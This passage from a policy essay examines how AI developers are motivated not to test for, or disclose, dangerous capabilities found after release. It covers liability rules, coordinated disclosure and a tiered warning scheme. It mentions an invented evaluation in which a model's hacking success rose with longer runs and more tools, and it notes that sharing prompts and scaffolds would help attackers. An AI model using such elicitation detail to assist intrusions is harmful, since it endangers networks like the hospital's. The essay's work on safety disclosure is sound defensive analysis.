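| California's SB 53 | No, because a planned test is not an incident | Office of Emergency Services, for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Probably not, for the same reason | A state office, for incidents | 72 hours | Attorney general |
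| AI LEAD Act (proposal) | Possibly, through liability for inadequate warnings | Not specified | None | Injured people and attorneys general |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill (proposal) | Probably, through liability for failure to warn | Distributors, deployers and end users | None | Injured people, in state courts |

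## Why a developer might not look or not tell

A developer that keeps testing a released model may have to report what it finds to officials and customers, and may later have to explain it to a jury. It can avoid this by not testing. If it does test and finds something, it has another reason to keep quiet, because attackers and competitors can also read a warning meant for customers.

### How knowledge creates liability

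Ramakrishnan argues that makers of potentially dangerous products often have an incentive not to test them, and that a company that comes across evidence of a danger has an incentive not to study or disclose it. The market creates much of this incentive, since bad news about a product damages a company's reputation and attracts scrutiny. Tort law adds to it because a test result can help an injured person prove that the product caused the harm. The result can also show that the company knew of the danger, which may lead a jury to award punitive damages.

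Meta's experience suggests why a developer might not look for harmful capabilities. More than a decade ago the company, then called Facebook, hired social scientists to study how its service affected users. In March 2026 it lost two jury trials, in New Mexico and Los Angeles, over harm to young users. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports that a former executive who testified in both trials thought the internal research seemed to contradict the company's public image. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* reports that one jury awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages.

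Commentators quickly drew lessons for AI. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* told company lawyers that every internal debate over features meant to hold users' attention is now potential evidence. In *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure*, Eberly suggests that some executives may become less willing to support research that could expose harm. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) adds that AI companies lack the legal protections that web platforms had for decades.

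These are predictions, and nobody has shown that AI developers test less because of the verdicts. That would be hard to show, since tests that were never run leave no record. Testing can also help a company in court. When the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Meta's trouble came partly from the gap between its research and its public statements, and a developer can reduce that gap by publishing its results.

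Ramakrishnan nevertheless expects the incentive to be stronger in AI than in many other industries. US regulators can demand tests or information from the makers of cars and chemicals, but he sees no comparable regime for AI. He warns against assuming either that AI companies care only about their own interests or that they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Why the type of liability matters

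A developer sued for negligence can cite its tests as evidence of care. Care is no defence under strict liability, but a test result can still supply missing evidence that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore argues that developers would want such evidence even less under strict liability. The developer's state of mind would matter less, but juries could still award more money against a company that knew of the danger.

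He illustrates this with a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. If an attacker uses a published model, the victims may be unable to prove which model it was, whereas a developer that offers its model through an API can keep records of each request. The developer therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that is the riskier form of release. Under negligence, it must weigh that advantage against the chance that a jury will call the release careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage.

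An invented example shows the size of these effects. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability its developer has not found, and there is a 20% chance someone will use it within a year to cause $10 million of harm. A test would cost $50,000. A warning would prevent 34% of the expected harm, which is the most favourable rate from the drug studies. It would also cost the developer $500,000 in lost business. If the developer finds the capability and stays silent, a successful claimant also receives $10 million in punitive damages.

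| | Does not test | Tests and stays silent | Tests and warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the harm | 20% | 20% | 13.2% |
| Chance that the victim can prove causation | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that the victim can prove carelessness | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| Damages if the victim wins | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the test and lost business | $0 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| **Expected total cost under negligence** | **$600,000** | **$3.29 million** | **$788,000** |
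| **Expected total cost under strict liability** | **$1 million** | **$3.65 million** | **$1.74 million** |

The first total, for example, is 20% × 50% × 60% × $10 million. Not testing is the cheapest choice under both rules. Compared with testing and warning, it saves the developer $188,000 under negligence and $738,000 under strict liability, even though a warning would reduce the expected harm to victims by $680,000. Staying silent after a test is by far the most expensive choice, so a developer whose managers are likely to block a warning has the strongest reason not to test.

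The result depends heavily on how easily victims can prove causation. If an API's records raise the chance of proof to 90% even without a test, testing and warning becomes the developer's cheapest choice under both rules. The incentive not to look is therefore likely to be strongest for published weights, which can be run without leaving such records.

### Making ignorance more expensive

Courts could treat a developer as having known about a danger it failed to test for. They already do this to some extent under the doctrine of constructive knowledge. In the example, under negligence, the victim has a 60% chance of proving that a developer that did not test was careless. If that chance rose to about 79%, testing and warning would become cheaper than not testing. But no developer can test for everything, and after an accident a lawyer can usually name a test that would have revealed the danger.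 If courts treated every untested danger as known, developers would be close to strictly liable, and careful testing would protect them much less.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead add extra damages. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay more than the victim's loss if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harmful incident, or had not hired independent experts to look for such risks. In the example, slightly more than $3.1 million in extra damages would make testing and warning cheaper under negligence. But the developer would pay only if someone were hurt, sued and won, so a company that thought its model's role would be hard to trace might still not test.

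Extra damages also do little when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety programme would leave a 1% risk of this, and a $50 million programme would leave a 0.5% risk. The second programme costs $40 million more and prevents $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected liability by only $25 million, because the developer cannot lose more than its $5 billion, and raising the damages would not change that. Under a negligence rule, the developer has a better reason to pay for the programme, since a careful company may escape liability altogether.

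For such cases, Ramakrishnan would consider making directors and senior executives personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired outside investigators. They could not pay for the damage either, but they would still have their own money to lose after the company ran out.

### Making disclosure safer

Another approach is to protect developers that disclose promptly. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) recommends legal protection for companies that report dangerous capabilities to the US government, modelled on a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information. It warns that if definitions are unclear, companies might report too much to avoid liability for silence, or too little for fear that a report would fall outside the protection.

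The protection could also be too broad. If it covered the harm itself, a developer could report a capability to an official, tell the hospital nothing and escape the patient's claim. A narrower law could stop lawyers from using the report as evidence but still let the patient sue, and could apply only if the developer had also told its customers. Even complete immunity would not help much in the example above, because most of the cost of testing and warning is lost business. Doing both would still cost the developer $550,000, only $50,000 less than the expected cost of not testing under negligence.

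Federal Rule of Evidence 407 addresses the fear that a jury will treat a later improvement as an admission of earlier fault. If a developer issues a warning after someone is hurt, that person cannot use it in federal court to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. But the rule covers only steps taken after the injury, so a patient hurt in May can use a warning sent in April. Even a warning sent after the injury can be used for other purposes, such as showing that a warning was feasible if the developer denies it.

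The rule protects tests even less than it protects warnings. Many federal courts distinguish an internal investigation from the corrective step that follows it, so a jury might hear about the 35% result even if it never heard about the warning. State courts have their own versions of the rule, and California's Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the state's version did not apply to strict products liability. A developer therefore takes on more legal risk by running a test than by sending the warning it would prompt.

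### Requiring the tests

Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability can fully offset the incentive not to look. He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate the risks of their models and must empower independent experts or officials to check that they do. Such a requirement is the strongest of the remedies because it removes the option of not knowing and doesn't depend on someone being hurt first.

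The main weakness of outside testing is the shortage of truly independent testers. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded many of the outside testing organizations and largely staff them. Some probably still own shares in their old companies, and the organizations rely on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to models. A legal right of access would remove that dependence but not the testers' financial and personal ties to developers. O'Brien and colleagues add that there is no clear way to settle disagreements between a hired evaluator and a developer about how serious a finding is.

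To catch latent capabilities, the requirement would have to apply again after release, perhaps at fixed intervals and whenever a much better scaffold appeared. It would also need to specify who receives the results. If only a regulator received them, the hospital group might know no more than before.

### How software security handles the problem

Even a developer with no fear of lawsuits might hesitate to warn, because the warning could help attackers. Researchers who find security flaws in software face the same problem. They usually handle it through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix and then publish the details.

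Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for such flaws, gives the maker 90 days to release a fix to users. If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix appears, so a fix on day 85 means publication on day 115. Otherwise the team publishes at the deadline (Google Project Zero, 2019). The deadline stops a company from keeping a reported flaw secret indefinitely, and the extra 30 days give people time to install the fix.

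Willis (2025) describes a delay that resembles the one between AI developers and deployers. A company that makes a chip or its software may have a fix ready before phone makers have added it to their products. To alert phone makers sooner, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so. It names the maker and the product and gives the dates, but leaves out technical details so that the alert is not, in Willis's words, "a blueprint for attackers".

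### Where the comparison breaks down

The timetable for disclosing software flaws assumes that a fix will arrive. A developer usually cannot remove a capability from a model without also losing useful skills, classifiers don't block every misuse, and the developer cannot change copies of weights it has already published. The period of keeping a capability private therefore has no natural end.

A software maker can also develop its fix without telling customers about the flaw, but the hospital's developer needs its customers to act, and it cannot expect 20,000 of them to keep the notice secret. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰).

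Much smaller groups have apparently failed to keep secrets. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can protect their customers sooner. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that Microsoft accused one of these companies of breaking a non-disclosure agreement in 2012 and suspected at least two others of leaks in 2021. In 2025, hackers breached more than 400 government agencies and companies through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software.

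According to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*, Microsoft notified members of its early warning system about the SharePoint flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first saw attempted attacks on July 7. The timing led some experts to suspect a leak, though Microsoft said it had several theories. Microsoft stopped giving some members code that demonstrates a flaw, and now gives them a more general written description at the same time as the fix.

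Keeping a capability secret also gives less protection than keeping a software flaw secret, because an attacker can buy access to the model and experiment. AISI has already published evidence that models get better at hacking when they run for longer, so a developer reveals little by saying that it used longer runs. But publishing the exact prompts and scaffold could save an attacker weeks of work.

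The developer's position is easier in one respect, because the hospital can disconnect a tool the day it receives a warning, whereas users of faulty software often have to wait for the maker's fix.

### Proposals and what developers have built

O'Brien and colleagues adapted coordinated disclosure to AI capabilities. Anyone who finds a dangerous capability would report it to a coordinator, ideally a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders", who could act on the danger. They estimated that an office of 15 people with about $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports annually.

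One of their invented scenarios suggests that when nobody can patch a capability, defenders can repair its targets instead. A developer finds that a model it is still training is much better at attacking critical infrastructure. The government uses the model to find weaknesses in that infrastructure and has them repaired. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks do little damage. In the hospital's case, this would mean repairing the network as well as restricting the assistant.

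The scheme would send reports mainly to government agencies and AI companies, although the defenders could include security teams and companies in affected industries. Congress has not created such an office. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order whose reporting rules O'Brien and colleagues wanted to strengthen.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, recommends standard reports for flaws that outsiders find in general-purpose models, legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it may affect. That system could include deployers, who often cannot tell whether a flaw found in one model also exists in theirs.

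So far, developers have mostly built channels for sharing information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* records that the Forum's member companies agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed the six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

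Competing companies have reasons to hesitate. O'Brien and colleagues found that developers feared leaks of trade secrets and were unsure whether sharing test results would break competition law. Song and colleagues argue that rivals can still gain by sharing some safety information, as Boeing and Airbus do, because an accident or attack harms everyone. The Frontier Model Forum's experience supports this argument. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that the Forum's members have shared all three kinds of information under rules that protect their intellectual property and comply with competition law.

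The Forum's next step is to extend information sharing to companies outside its membership, starting with other leading AI developers. Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes voluntary briefings in which a developer tells a government agency about a new capability, and calls for clearer legal protection to encourage them. Neither channel is designed to reach deployers such as hospitals. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell other developers' models through their cloud services, so they could pass a warning on to many deployers if the sharing agreement allowed it.

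### A tiered warning for the hospital group

The best existing template for a warning that does not help attackers comes from biology. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides test results into those a developer should publish, share only with trusted experts, or keep private. The main findings are usually public. Details of scaffolds and further training go to trusted experts, although many of the experts consulted wanted them published. Exploitable weaknesses of a particular model stay private, but the developer may tell deployers who need to know.

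Applied to the invented hacking result, the tiers might look like this:

| Tier | Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Public | All 20,000 customers and everyone else | The 35% figure, affected versions, broad test conditions, limits of the test and what to restrict |
| Trusted | Other developers, makers of software that connects models to tools, and customers with a particular need | The kinds of tools, approximate running times and signs of misuse to look for |
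| Private | The developer's own testers and government bodies such as AISI | The exact prompts, the scaffold and full records of successful attacks |

All customers belong in the public tier, so the developer should write their notice on the assumption that attackers will read it. It could say:

> In new tests, this model broke into practice networks in 35% of attempts, up from the 4% we reported at release. The model has not changed, but we gave it more time and more tools in these tests. We told it to attack, so the result does not show how often it would attack unasked. Do not let it run programs on a network that holds sensitive records or controls equipment. If it reads messages from outside your organization, do not let it run programs at all. If you cannot disconnect a tool today, have a person approve every command. We will update this notice within 14 days.

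The hospital's technicians could follow these instructions without knowing how the researchers obtained the result. An attacker would learn that the model was worth trying, but would still have to work out the prompts and build the scaffold. If the hospital wanted to know whether its set-up was vulnerable, the developer could run the test on a copy of it and report the outcome without sharing the method.

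The developer could brief the trusted and private tiers a few days before publishing, so that toolmakers could block dangerous combinations and its own engineers could improve the classifiers. It should set the publication date in advance, as Project Zero does, and publish immediately if attacks begin. The Forum suggests that information about a model's specific weaknesses could be shared more widely after a fixed period, such as 12 months, but many deployers will have moved to a newer model by then.

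Tiers also help when a developer only suspects that a model has a capability. It could ask AISI or another developer to try to reproduce the capability before deciding whether to write to all 20,000 customers. If the suspicion proved wrong, few people would have received a false alarm.
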